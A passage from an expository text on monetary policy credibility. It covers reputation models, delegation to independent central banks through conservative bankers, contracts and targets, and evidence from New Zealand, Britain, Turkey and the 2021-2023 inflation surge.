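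Most policymakers are more patient than that. At an interest rate of 5%, next year counts about 95% as much as this one. But a minister who sees a 60% chance of losing office each year, and cares about nothing afterwards, counts next year only 40% as much. That minister would break the promise if trust returned after a year, but keep it if trust never returned.

In Barro and Gordon's own version, each extra point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit. The gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation then equals the harm from the year of discretion that follows. Because later harm counts for less, the bank always breaks the promise. It can still keep a promise of slightly higher inflation, which is less tempting to break. If discretion produces 4% inflation and next year counts 90% as much as this one, the lowest rate the bank can credibly promise is about 0.2%.

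Reputation is a weaker restraint in an emergency. If a crisis raises the bank's output target from 4% to 8% above natural for one year, the bank gains 32 from a surprise, twice what it would lose the year after. This adds to Barro and Gordon's reasons for expecting high inflation in wartime, when governments also care less about the future.

### Why the threat might fail

The calculation changes if everyone knows when the bank's last year will be. In that year it has no future trust to lose, so it inflates, and people expect this. A year earlier, the bank knows that the final year will bring a loss of 32 whatever it does, so it has no reason to keep its promise then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the promise fails from the start. A bank that might close in any year avoids this problem, because the risk of closing only makes the future count for less. Rogoff (1986),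 in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, doubts that any real policymaker has a literally fixed horizon.

The threat also requires people to react to a breach in the same way, although nobody organizes them. Each union is only trying to forecast inflation. After a breach, it expects 4% because it thinks everyone else does, and the bank's best response to those expectations is to deliver 4%. A union that still expected zero would accept too small a raise for its members.

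But other beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. If people treated a breach as a single lapse and immediately expected zero inflation again, the bank would lose nothing by breaking its promise. If next year counts 90% as much as this one, the bank would keep a promise of any inflation rate from 0% to 4%. An economy could stay at 3%, with a loss of 25 a year, even though everyone would be better off at zero. Barro acknowledged that it is unclear how an economy would settle on the best of these outcomes. In Rogoff's view, the theory has replaced a problem of cooperation with one of coordination.

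Trust also returns in an odd way in Barro and Gordon's account. People punish any departure from the inflation rate they expected, even a lower rate. After a breach, the bank regains their trust by delivering the 4% they now expect. If it delivered zero inflation to show that it had reformed, it would suffer a loss of 64 and another year of distrust.

### A bank that might be tough

*Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1984) offered a more natural account, in which people do not know what kind of policymaker they face. A tough policymaker always delivers zero inflation, while an ordinary one has the aims in the running example.

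Suppose the bank will operate for two years, which count equally, and the public thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is tough. If an ordinary bank inflates in the first year, the public learns that it is not tough. Its loss is 8 that year and 32 the next, a total of 40. If it delivers zero inflation in the first year, people still think it may be tough, so they expect only 2.7% in the second year, and the bank then chooses 3.3%. Its losses are 16 and 22.2, a total of 38.2, so it does better by pretending to be tough for the first year. Over ten years, an ordinary bank would pretend for nine. In *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, Driffill describes as a central result of the research that doubt about the policymaker can keep inflation at zero for most of the time, even when the end date is known.

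The doubt harms a bank that really is tough. In the second year people expect 2.7% inflation, the bank delivers zero, and output falls 2.7% below its natural level. Backus and Driffill used this mechanism to explain why reducing inflation can cause a recession even when prices can adjust freely.

These results are fragile. If the chance that the bank is tough is one in ten instead of one in five, an ordinary bank does better by inflating in the first year. Rogoff objects that nobody knows where the public's initial beliefs come from, and that small changes in them can alter the outcome. The results also depend on whether the tough policymaker is a machine that never inflates or a person who can choose. A person might push inflation below zero for a while because an ordinary policymaker would not find that worth imitating.

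### Honest errors

*Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri, 1984) drops the assumption that the public can see whether the central bank has kept its promise. In its example, the money supply grows faster than the Federal Reserve had planned. Officials say that people want to hold more money, so the extra growth will not raise prices. Critics suspect the officials of trying to create jobs. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the officials' forecast of the demand for money is private.

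If people excused every overshoot, the bank could cheat freely, so they have to punish high inflation even when it may have been an honest error. Suppose forecasting errors create a 10% chance of a year of distrust when the bank keeps its promise, and a deliberate 2% surprise raises that chance to 70%. The surprise still gains 8 but adds only 60 percentage points to the risk of punishment, so deterring it requires the bank to value next year about 90% as much as this one, rather than half as much. The economy also suffers occasional bouts of high expected inflation even when the bank keeps its promise.

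McCallum (1984), in *Credibility and Monetary Policy*, replies that people can detect cheating over several years, because money will grow faster on average. This is true, but the delay weakens the threat of losing the public's trust. If the public needs three years to be sure, the bank gains 8 in each of them. Even if trust then never returned, the bank would keep its promise only if it valued each year at least 69% as much as the one before, instead of at least a third as much.

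A central bank can make it easier to see when it has broken a promise. Stokey describes a model by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe in which a bank that cannot commit may prefer to fix its exchange rate rather than the growth of money. Inflation may vary more, but everyone can check an exchange rate, so honest errors do not cause distrust.

A central bank may also prefer to keep its intentions unclear. *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information* (Cukierman and Meltzer, 1986) models a policymaker whose priorities shift over time and are known only to him. He may have reason to control the money supply loosely, because this hides his intentions. McCallum suspected in 1984 that the Federal Reserve did not want the public to understand its plans. The Fed announced wide target ranges for several measures of money, and started each year's target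 from wherever the money supply had ended up, so it never had to make up for past misses.

### Can a central bank simply refrain?

McCallum later argued that a central bank needs no device to avoid the inflation bias. In *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?* (McCallum, 1996), he accepted that officials are tempted, which Blinder denies. He thought the Federal Reserve's policymakers would have liked unemployment to average 4–4.5% rather than 5.5–6% if this brought no extra inflation. But thoughtful officials know that inflation surprises average out to zero, so they can decide not to attempt them. In the running example, such a bank would treat the gap between actual and expected inflation as beyond its control. It would then consider only the harm from inflation and choose zero inflation.

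McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) adds that a bank can show this restraint and still respond to shocks, since average inflation and the response to a slump are separate choices. It also argues that a contract between a government and its central bank only moves the temptation elsewhere.

Barro had already given the main reply in 1984, which is that people who know officials can gain by cheating will not expect low inflation in the first place. McCallum's officials could gain 8 by cheating in any year but never do, and he does not explain why. This is a good objection if officials consider only one year at a time. If they also care about later years, Barro and Gordon's calculation explains why they would not cheat, but McCallum's claim then depends on the same conditions as Barro and Gordon's.

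A bank that people distrust at the start has a harder task. McCallum concedes that people take time to believe in a new policy. Suppose they begin by expecting 4% inflation and halve their forecast after each year in which the bank delivers zero inflation. The last column compares the bank's total loss so far with what it would have lost by continuing to deliver 4%, which is 32 a year.

| Year | Expected inflation | Loss that year | Extra loss so far |
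|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 64 | 32 |
| 2 | 2% | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 1% | 25 | 29 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 20.3 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 18.1 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 0.125% | 17.0 | −11.7 |

A Federal Reserve chair who cared only about their four-year term would not exercise restraint, because it brings a net benefit only in the sixth year.

### The Volcker disinflation

Paul Volcker became chair in August 1979, when American inflation was in double digits. That October the Federal Reserve announced that it would focus on controlling the money supply. The public had reason to doubt this. Barro saw little sign in the data that money growth had become steadier, and McCallum calculates that for a while in early 1980 the interest rate was more than 10 percentage points below the rate given by Taylor's formula. Policy then became much tighter. Unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, and inflation fell to about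 4%.

Economists measure the harm from a disinflation by the sacrifice ratio, the percentage of a year's output lost for each point by which inflation falls. In 1978 Arthur Okun collected six estimates, which ranged from 6 to 18 and averaged 10. According to McCallum's 1984 review, Benjamin Friedman put the extra unemployment in 1980–82 at the equivalent of about 5 percentage points for one year. Since inflation fell by 5 points, this implied a sacrifice ratio of 2.5 to 3. But unemployment stayed high, and including most of 1983 raised the ratio to between 5 and 6, which is equal to or slightly below Okun's lowest estimate.

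Benjamin Friedman, Robert Gordon and George Perry concluded that credibility had made little difference, because equations based on data from before 1980 had predicted the episode fairly well. Perry's own results were less clear, because wages rose more slowly than his equation predicted in all seven quarters from late 1981 to mid-1983. That would be expected if people had begun to believe the Federal Reserve, but the gaps were small compared with the equation's usual errors.

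McCallum answered that the policy had never been credible, so its results could not show what a credible policy would have achieved. The economist Herbert Stein had listed six features that make a disinflation believable, including bipartisan support and numerical goals that anyone could check. McCallum found only one of them, the refusal to rely on wage and price policies instead. Backus and Driffill (1986), in *Credible Disinflation in Closed and Open Economies*, likewise argue that governments' inability to commit partly explains high sacrifice ratios.

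On its own, this defence makes the theory impossible to refute. If disinflation had done little economic damage, that would have proved that credibility works, but severe damage proves only that credibility was missing. Perry pointed out that nobody had measured what people believed about the Federal Reserve's aims.

Using surveys of professional forecasters, King and Lu (2021) find in *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation* that forecasters persistently underestimated inflation before about 1980 and persistently overestimated it afterwards. *Evolving Reputation for Commitment* (King and Lu, 2025) defines reputation as the probability that people assign to having a policymaker who keeps to announced plans. It estimates that this probability was near zero at the end of 1980 and then rose gradually. In a simulation, a committed policymaker who ignored the effect of policy on people's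 beliefs took much longer to bring inflation down than the Federal Reserve did. A distrusted policymaker has a reason to cut inflation quickly, because a sharp cut is harder to mistake for the behaviour of someone who cannot commit.

Forecasters who extrapolated from past inflation would also have guessed too low while it rose and too high while it fell. But King and Lu's model closely reproduces the path of inflation without using inflation data to estimate reputation. They also find that the effect of an inflation surprise on long-term forecasts changed over time roughly as their theory predicts, which a fixed habit of extrapolation would not explain. The evidence supports McCallum's claim that people doubted the policy, though it cannot show how much less unemployment a trusted policy would have caused.

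The episode also supports his later claim that a central bank can choose restraint, since the Federal Reserve brought inflation down without a new law or a binding rule. In Barro and Gordon's example, trust returns after one period of punishment, but the Federal Reserve had to earn it over several years, through a deep recession that many officials might not have been willing to cause. King and Lu do not explain why some policymakers keep their promises, because they assume in their model that some can commit and others cannot. In their 2025 version, a new policymaker may inherit some, but not necessarily all, of a predecessor's reputation.

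## Handing the decision to an independent central bank

A government that does not trust itself to keep inflation low can delegate monetary policy to someone with different aims, different incentives or more protection from political pressure. The theory of inflation bias gave governments a reason to do so. *The quest for nominal stability* (2025), a review from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, states that the reforms of the 1990s rested on the view that high inflation came from politicians' incentives rather than policy mistakes.

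Three designs for delegation can be compared in the running example with shocks. Output y is p − e + s, the shock s has a variance of 18, and society's loss is p² + (y − 4)². The average loss is 41 under discretion, 34 under rigid zero inflation and 25 under the ideal rule.

### A banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposes appointing a central banker who gives inflation more weight than society does. Suppose the banker gives it double weight and therefore minimizes 2p² + (y − 4)². For any level of expected inflation, the banker's best choice is

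p = (e + 4 − s)/3

People forecast correctly on average only if they expect 2% inflation, so the banker chooses p = 2 − s/3. Average inflation is half what it was under discretion. But the banker offsets a third of each shock instead of half, so output falls by 4% in a slump instead of 3%. Measured by society's own aims, the loss is 80 in a slump, 20 in a normal year and zero in a boom, for an average of 30.

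A banker who gives inflation three times society's weight does slightly better, with an average loss of 29. Above that weight, the weaker response to shocks adds more to the loss than the lower inflation removes. The loss is 31.2 with ten times society's weight, and 34 with a banker who cares only about inflation and keeps it at zero every year. Rogoff proves more generally that the best banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

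### A penalty for each point of inflation

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, leaves the banker's aims alone and changes the pay. Under the ideal rule, people expect zero inflation, and a very small surprise would lower society's loss at a rate of 8 per point. The rate is the same in slumps, normal years and booms. A penalty of 8 per point therefore cancels the temptation exactly. The banker minimizes p² + (y − 4)² + 8p, which gives

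p = (e − s)/2

The only forecast that is right on average is now zero. The banker then sets p = −s/2, which is the ideal rule, and the average loss is 25. Because the penalty rises by the same amount for each extra point of inflation, it lowers inflation equally in all years and does not weaken the response to shocks.

When prices fall, the penalty becomes a bonus. The banker loses 24 in a slump, when inflation is 3%, and gains 24 in a boom, when it is −3%. Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that only the penalty for an additional point of inflation affects the banker's decisions, so the government can pay a salary high enough to make the job worth taking.

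The contract works only if the government knows what the banker wants. Blinder thinks central bankers are content with natural output. If the government imposes the same penalty on such a banker, people expect prices to fall by 4% a year, and the average loss is again 41. Debelle and Fischer warn of this danger when the banker's aims are unknown.

### A target below the rate society wants

Svensson's alternative needs no bonuses or fines. In Svensson (1995), *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, the government gives the bank an inflation target equal to the best inflation rate minus the inflation bias. In the example this is 0 − 4 = −4%, and a banker who tries to hit it minimizes

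(p + 4)² + (y − 4)²

Since (p + 4)² equals p² + 8p + 16, this is Walsh's contract plus a constant that doesn't affect any decision. The banker again follows the ideal rule, and the loss is 25.

Inflation averages zero, so the bank overshoots its target by an average of 4 points, and everyone expects it to. A government that wanted 2% inflation would have to announce a target of −2%. Svensson accepts that inflation may exceed such targets on average and that the targets may not be fully credible, but he thinks they are much easier to introduce than contracts.

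In practice, governments announce the inflation rate they want, which is enough if the bank aims for natural output. A banker who minimizes p² + y² also chooses p = −s/2, and society's loss is again 25. The government can get this result by appointing someone with that aim or by writing the aim into the bank's instructions.

| Who decides | Average inflation | Share of each shock offset | Average loss |
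|---|---|---|---|
| Government with discretion | 4% | One half | 41 |
| Banker with double weight on inflation | 2% | One third | 30 |
| Banker who pays 8 per point | 0% | One half | 25 |
| Banker with a target of −4% | 0% | One half | 25 |
| Banker who aims for natural output | 0% | One half | 25 |

The table's ranking, which makes Rogoff's banker look obsolete, depends on the temptation being the same every year. Svensson shows that if a slump in output tends to last, the temptation varies with the state of the economy, and a fixed target removes only the average part of the bias. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, consider unions that learn something about a shock before they sign. If the unions know that a slump is coming, under Walsh's penalty they will expect 6% inflation, the banker will deliver it, and output will still fall by the full 6%.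 A banker who faced the same penalty but put double the weight on inflation would deliver only 3%. Herrendorf and Lockwood conclude that a government may want such a banker even if it can also use contracts and targets.

### Who chooses the goal

Debelle and Fischer distinguish two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence if it can set the final goals of monetary policy, for example by deciding that stable output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to pursue its goals, which today mostly means setting the interest rate. They say the Federal Reserve has considerable goal independence because its mandate is vague. A bank told to make the money supply grow by 4% a year would have neither kind.

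None of the theories gives a good reason for goal independence. In Walsh's and Svensson's designs, the government has to set the penalty or the target. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, adds that a bank left to choose its own goal may choose badly. Society gains by appointing a banker stricter than itself, and for the same reason that banker would like to hand over to someone stricter still. The process ends with a bank that gives unemployment no weight, however much the public cares about it.

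*Institutions for Monetary Stability* takes the opposite view, recommending that central banks choose their own goals and instruments so that they can quickly apply advances in economics. Politicians would choose a board of trustees with long terms, and the trustees would choose the policymakers. This addresses ignorance of economics as well as the temptation to inflate, but voters would have little say over how much unemployment to accept for the sake of lower inflation. In *Central Bank Independence*, Wilkins (2026) defines independence as operational freedom to pursue a mandate that the public has set, combined with "hard accountability". This is closer to Debelle and Fischer's definition.

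### New Zealand's contract with its governor

The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989*, which took effect in February 1990, made keeping prices stable the primary function of monetary policy. Before appointing a governor, the finance minister had to agree on targets with the candidate, publish them and present them to parliament. The governor then had a legal duty to make the Bank's actions consistent with the targets. The governor also had to publish a statement at least every six months explaining how the Bank would meet the targets and reviewing its record.

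Reddell explains in *Time to reform the governance of the Reserve Bank* (2015) that the Act gave the Bank's powers to the governor alone so that one person would be responsible if things went wrong. The minister could dismiss the governor for cause, which according to Walsh could include missing the targets.

The first agreement allowed the Bank to miss its 0–2% range after events such as a jump in import prices, a change in sales taxes or an outbreak of livestock disease. It also addressed wage setters, whose expectations mattered, by stating that the Bank would not accommodate wage increases inconsistent with the targets and that such increases would not automatically reopen the agreement (New Zealand Gazette, *Education and Finance Notices*, 1990).

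The government could still override the Bank. On the minister's advice, the governor-general could order the Bank to pursue a different economic objective for up to 12 months, and could renew the order. The minister had to publish the order and present it to parliament. The Act also protected the Bank against less visible pressure. If the minister told it to buy or sell foreign currency in a way that conflicted with stable prices, the governor could refuse until the minister used the override.

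Walsh considered this the closest any country had come to a performance contract. The government set the goal, the Bank chose the means, and the government could dismiss the governor over the result. But dismissal is a cruder penalty than a charge for each percentage point of inflation, because a governor who expects to miss the target range anyway has little reason to care whether inflation ends up at 3% or 5%. The government may also be reluctant to dismiss a governor whose surprise inflation has just helped it. Walsh answers that a government can always find a replacement and wants low inflation in future, so it has a reason to carry out the threat.

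The first test came in 1995, when the Bank forecast that consumer price inflation would exceed 3%. But it argued that its own measure of underlying inflation would peak at 1.9%, just inside the target range. Walsh took this as a sign that the Bank could get around the Act's accountability rules. The governor, Don Brash, stayed in office until 2002. The exceptions for outside shocks made it hard to tell when a governor had failed.

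### The Bank of England's letters

Britain had an inflation target from 1992, but its finance minister, the chancellor of the exchequer, still set interest rates. Walsh called this the weakest commitment among the reforms he compared, because no law backed it. In May 1997, days after Labour won a general election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, gave the Bank of England the power to set rates. The Bank of England Act 1998 put the arrangement into law. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, treats the Act as the practical end of a rapid worldwide revolution in economic policymaking.

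Under the Act, the Bank must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's policies for growth and employment. The Treasury must define price stability in writing at least once a year. In 1997 it set a target of 2.5% inflation on an index that excluded mortgage interest, and since December 2003 the target has been 2% on the consumer price index. A committee of nine, four of them outsiders appointed by the chancellor, votes on interest rates. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why, what the committee is doing about it and when inflation should return to the target. The governor sent the first letter in 2007, and inflation of 3.5% in September 2026 was high enough to require one.

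Britain therefore has instrument independence without goal independence, as Debelle and Fischer recommend. It follows Walsh's contract much less closely. The governor must write a letter when inflation is too low as well as when it is too high, but this is embarrassing at most, and the chancellor cannot dismiss committee members merely for missing the target. Britain relies mainly on giving the decision to unelected people whose instructions put employment second. This resembles the last row of the table and works only if committee members do not privately want output above its natural level.

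### McCallum's objection

All three designs assume that the government will leave the arrangement in place. McCallum argues in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that the government and the central bank should count as a single decision-maker, so any commitment problem applies to the two together.

Suppose that, in the running example, a government has adopted Walsh's contract, and unions that trust it have agreed wages expecting zero inflation. If the government now tells the banker that it will waive the penalty, the banker raises inflation by 2 points and society's loss falls by 8. The government is therefore tempted by the same gain that tempted the central bank to break its promise.

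Henrik Jensen modeled the objection formally in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (1997). In his model, a government can revise the banker's contract after people have formed their expectations, and the easier this is, the less delegation helps. The example gives a similar result. If waiving the penalty would add more than 8 to the government's loss, the contract stands. If it would add less, people expect the government to waive the penalty, and inflation averages 4% as before. The government could still keep a milder contract with a penalty of 4 per point, as long as waiving it would add just over 2 to the loss. That contract holds average inflation to 2% and the average loss to 29.

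In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021), Rogoff recalls that early on, referees dismissed an independent central bank as a "superficial veil" that a government could remove whenever it liked. He answered, then and later, that an institution creates useful obstacles to interference even if it cannot prevent it. Walsh similarly argues that a law is harder to change than a policy, especially if the change requires a large majority or a public announcement. In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo show how political institutions can slow or prevent the rewriting of a delegation contract, or reduce the gain from rewriting it.

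A delay in changing the law can protect a central bank even when the change is politically harmless to the government, for the same reason that a bank can safely change its target with enough notice. If repealing the law takes 18 months, unions on one-year deals will have signed new ones before the repeal is complete. Delay is less useful against a government that wants to reduce the real value of its debt, because some of its lenders will still hold bonds they bought ten years earlier.

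A statute may do little to protect a central bank's independence, as New Zealand's history shows. A history by the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2012) describes how a 1933 law gave the Bank a high degree of independence and limited its lending to the government. Labour won the 1935 election and made changing that law one of its first priorities. In 1936 it instructed the Bank to carry out the government's monetary policy and removed the lending limits. It then borrowed from the Bank to support dairy prices and build housing. From 1939 the Bank had to obey the finance minister's written instructions. No minister ever formally issued one, because the possibility was enough to make the Bank comply.

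### Who can undo the device, how fast and at what price

McCallum is right that delegation does not remove the temptation, but it can make giving in harder, as the reply argues. How much harder depends on who can undo the delegation, how quickly, and what they would lose by doing so. The European Central Bank is a useful comparison because a treaty protects its mandate and forbids it to take instructions from governments.

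| Device | Who can undo it | How fast | At what price |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's target under the 1989 Act | Minister and governor together | At once | Publishing the new target |
| New Zealand's price stability goal | Government, by an override | At once, for renewable periods of up to 12 months | Publishing the order |
| Britain's inflation target | Chancellor | At once | Publishing the new target |
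| The Bank of England's control of interest rates | Treasury, in extreme economic circumstances | At once, for up to 28 days, or three months if both houses of Parliament agree | Declaring an emergency and defending it in Parliament |
| Either country's central bank law | A majority in parliament | Usually months | Open debate |
| The European Central Bank's mandate | All member states | Usually years | Agreement and ratification in every country |

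By this test, the British target is weaker than its reputation suggests. The chancellor, who has the most to gain from a boom before an election, can change it alone and without notice. The main protection is that the change would be public, so lenders would demand higher interest the same day and people would know whom to blame for the next rise in prices. In New Zealand, the minister needed the governor's agreement to change the target, but could get around this by using the override.

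The penalty for undoing a device also has to be large enough in bad years. In the crisis described earlier, the gain from surprise inflation was 32 instead of 8. A political penalty of 10 would protect a promise of zero inflation in ordinary years but not in that one. Some exceptions carry almost no penalty. Fischer describes how the Bank of England exceeded the legal limit on its banknotes in several nineteenth-century crises, and Parliament typically passed a law afterwards to excuse it. Survival through quiet decades is therefore weak evidence that a device is strong. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility that political pressure for inflation was unusually low in recent decades, and that the commitment problem is less fully solved than most economists think.

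Making a central bank's arrangements harder to change also makes mistakes harder to correct. The penalty of 8 in Walsh's contract is right only while policymakers want output 4% above natural. If they come to want 6%, it should be 12. New Zealand has kept its arrangements fairly easy to change. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018* replaced the single goal of stable prices with two economic objectives, one of which was to support employment. In December 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Reserve Bank of New Zealand*, a new government removed the employment objective. Parliament made both changes in public, so neither was the sort of surprise at issue in the theory, but they show that a change of government can be enough to rewrite a central bank's goal. The same three questions apply to a board or trust that a company creates to hold itself to a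 promise.

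## What the evidence says about independence and inflation targets

If delegation works, countries with more independent central banks should have lower inflation. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) tested this prediction on more countries than any earlier study. It opens with a children's story in which Frog puts a box of cookies on a high shelf so that he and Toad will stop eating them, and Toad points out that they can climb the ladder. Governments can also undo or ignore their own arrangements, so the paper measures both central bank laws and what governments did in practice.

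### Laws and governors

Cukierman and colleagues measured legal independence in up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, over four periods between 1950 and 1989. They scored 16 features of each central bank's charter from 0 to 1 and combined the scores into an index. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scored 1, and a term of less than four years scored 0. Limits on lending to the government carry half the weight in the index. The rest depends on how the governor is appointed and dismissed, who makes policy, and how much priority the law gives to stable prices. To measure actual independence, they counted how often the governor changed and sent a questionnaire to specialists on 23 countries.

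Among industrial countries, those that scored half a point higher on the index of legal independence had inflation roughly 3 percentage points lower. Among developing countries, legal independence made no visible difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. One extra change every five years was associated with a rise in inflation from, say, 10% to about 17%. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had some of the highest inflation in the sample, although their central banks had more legal independence than most.

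The result for industrial countries came entirely from the limits on lending to the government. The governor's tenure, the bank's control over policy and its legal objective had no significant explanatory power. This fits Calvo's theory, in which governments create inflation to raise revenue, better than Barro and Gordon's, in which they do so to raise output. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that this also makes the result less relevant to the United States, where the central bank cannot finance the government directly.

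Causation also ran in both directions. From one period to the next, frequent changes of governor predicted higher inflation, and high inflation predicted more changes of governor. Cukierman and colleagues suggest that inflation damages a central bank's public standing, which reduces its authority over policy and leads to more inflation.

### Lower inflation without lower growth

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries. Those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation between 1955 and 1988. But there was little evidence that political control affected the average level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates.

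Barro and Gordon's theory predicts the result for averages. The result for variability is harder to reconcile with Rogoff's theory, in which a strict central banker offsets less of each shock, so output should vary more. Perhaps politically controlled banks also cause swings in output, for example by stimulating the economy before elections. Or 16 countries may be too few to reveal the difference.

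Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, cites three studies, one of them his own, in which reducing inflation seemed to raise unemployment more in countries with more independent central banks. In theory, unemployment should rise less in those countries, because people should believe an independent bank sooner when it promises lower inflation, and so accept smaller raises. One possible explanation is that people who are used to low inflation sign longer contracts, so wages take longer to adjust.

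### Does independence cause low inflation?

Posen doubts that independence is the underlying cause of low inflation. He argues that because disinflation hurts some people, a central bank keeps its independence only if a powerful group defends it, most likely the financial industry. In his account, bankers' opposition to inflation leads governments to grant independence and protects the central bank when it raises interest rates.

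He expects this opposition to be most effective under four conditions:

- Banks offer every kind of financial service, so the industry does not split into rival camps.
- The central bank does not supervise banks, so they have no other quarrel with it.
- The country is a federation, which favours lobbies organized at national level.
- Few parties sit in the legislature, so a lobby can concentrate on their leaders.

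Posen combined these conditions into a single measure and applied it to 17 rich countries for 1950–89, then to a larger group that included 15 developing countries for 1960–89. He concludes that central banks have been most independent where the financial sector's opposition to inflation was strongest. A law making the central bank independent is therefore unlikely to keep inflation down for long without such opposition.

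This test is limited because it measures what bankers want only indirectly, by how banking and politics are organized. West Germany was a federation with the kind of banks Posen expects to oppose inflation, but many of its voters remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, which could also explain its low inflation. Britain and New Zealand are not federations, yet both had low inflation for many years after their reforms. This is only mild evidence against Posen, because inflation was low in most rich countries then.

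The worldwide fall in inflation also makes it hard to judge inflation targets. In a 2005 study, Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that had adopted targets in the 1990s with 13 that had not. Inflation fell further in the seven, but it had started higher there. Countries with unusually high inflation tend to move back towards the average whatever they do, a pattern called regression to the mean.

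Once Ball and Sheridan allowed for each country's starting point, they found no clear benefit from inflation targets for inflation, output or interest rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inflation falls from 8% to 2.5% in countries with targets and from 4% to 2% in countries without them. The fall is 3.5 points larger in the countries with targets, but if a country without a target also went from 8% to 2.5%, the target may have made no difference.

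The study's comparison group included Germany, whose central bank was already trusted, and several countries that had to reduce inflation to qualify for the euro, so it did not consist of countries with unrestrained discretion. The study therefore casts doubt on whether targets work better than other commitment devices, but it does not show that commitment is useless.

The timing of reforms creates a similar problem for research on independence. Romelli, in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, tracks central bank laws in 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 and finds that reforms tend to follow high inflation. Comparing a country's inflation before and after a reform may then exaggerate the benefit, because some of the inflation would have faded anyway, while comparing different countries in the same year may hide it, because those with the worst inflation have the most reason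 to reform.

Thomas Drechsel avoided this problem in a 2024 paper by studying political pressure instead of laws. He used archival records to count meetings and calls between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Because a meeting may not involve pressure, Drechsel identified the effects of pressure using a period in late 1971, when Nixon is known to have pressed Arthur Burns for looser policy before an election. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade without raising output.

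This is what Barro and Gordon would expect, and it is better evidence of causation than the comparisons between countries. But the estimate depends heavily on one episode. Nixon had also just ended the dollar's link to gold and imposed controls on wages and prices, so it is hard to isolate the effect of his pressure on Burns.

### Turkey's governors

In 2001 a Turkish law made price stability the central bank's main goal and let the bank choose how to pursue it. After a constitutional change took effect in 2018, the president could appoint and dismiss governors by decree. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed one governor in July 2019 and another in November 2020. In March 2021 he dismissed a third, Naci Ağbal, two days after the bank raised its interest rate from 17% to 19%.

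Under Ağbal's successor, the bank began cutting its rate in September 2021. Inflation rose from 16% in March 2021 to more than 85% in October 2022, when the bank's rate was 10.5%, so the real interest rate was deeply negative. The official inflation target was 5% throughout. Erdoğan changed course after winning re-election in 2023, and by March 2024 the bank had raised its rate to 50%. Inflation was still above 30% at the end of 2025.

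A legal index can easily miss a change like the one in 2018. In Cukierman and colleagues' index, the rules on dismissing a governor count for one-twentieth of the total. If a country that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy lets its president dismiss governors at will, its score falls by 0.04.

How often the governor changes is a better measure of independence in this case. Turkey changed governor five times between July 2019 and February 2024, which is more than once a year. Cukierman and colleagues found the clearest link between turnover and inflation when governors changed at least once every four years. This measure also has a flaw, because a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades. Of the industrial countries in their data, Iceland had the fewest changes of governor and the highest inflation.

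Turkey's experience is strong evidence that a law and a target do little if the president can replace whoever applies them. It is weaker evidence for time inconsistency, since Erdoğan's theory of interest rates would have led to bad policy even without a temptation to surprise anyone.

### The missed targets of 2021 to 2023

Central bank independence did not prevent the worst inflation in about 40 years. British inflation peaked in the same month as Turkey's, when inflation in the euro area was 10.6%. Inflation also rose far above target in the United States, Canada, Sweden and New Zealand.

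Long-run inflation expectations moved much less. In the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, average expected inflation five years ahead rose from about 1.7% in early 2021 to 2.2% in late 2022. Before the pandemic, the typical American household in the University of Michigan's survey expected inflation of about 2.5% over the next five to ten years, and in 2022 it expected about 3%.

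For the theory of inflation bias, these expectations matter more than the missed targets. Even the ideal rule in the running example allows some inflation in a slump, but people still expect zero inflation on average. In 2022 most people evidently did not conclude that central banks had abandoned their targets. The fairly painless fall in American inflation after 2022 is also consistent with this.

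Other explanations fit too. People may have expected energy prices and shipping costs to return to normal, whoever was setting interest rates. The fall in these costs would have reduced inflation whether or not central banks were credible. Professional forecasters also tend to write down the official target when asked about inflation in the distant future. Almost every rich country had an independent central bank by then, so there was no good comparison group.

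The length of the overshoot is harder to excuse than its height. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said in October 2026 that inflation had been above the central bank's objective for close to six years, according to the Federal Reserve's transcript. Under the ideal rule in the running example, inflation is above target in one year out of four, so if each year were independent, the probability of six in a row would be about 1 in 4,000. The true probability is much higher, because real shocks last longer than a year and a pandemic and two wars came in quick succession. Still, each additional year above target makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

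### The Federal Reserve since 2025

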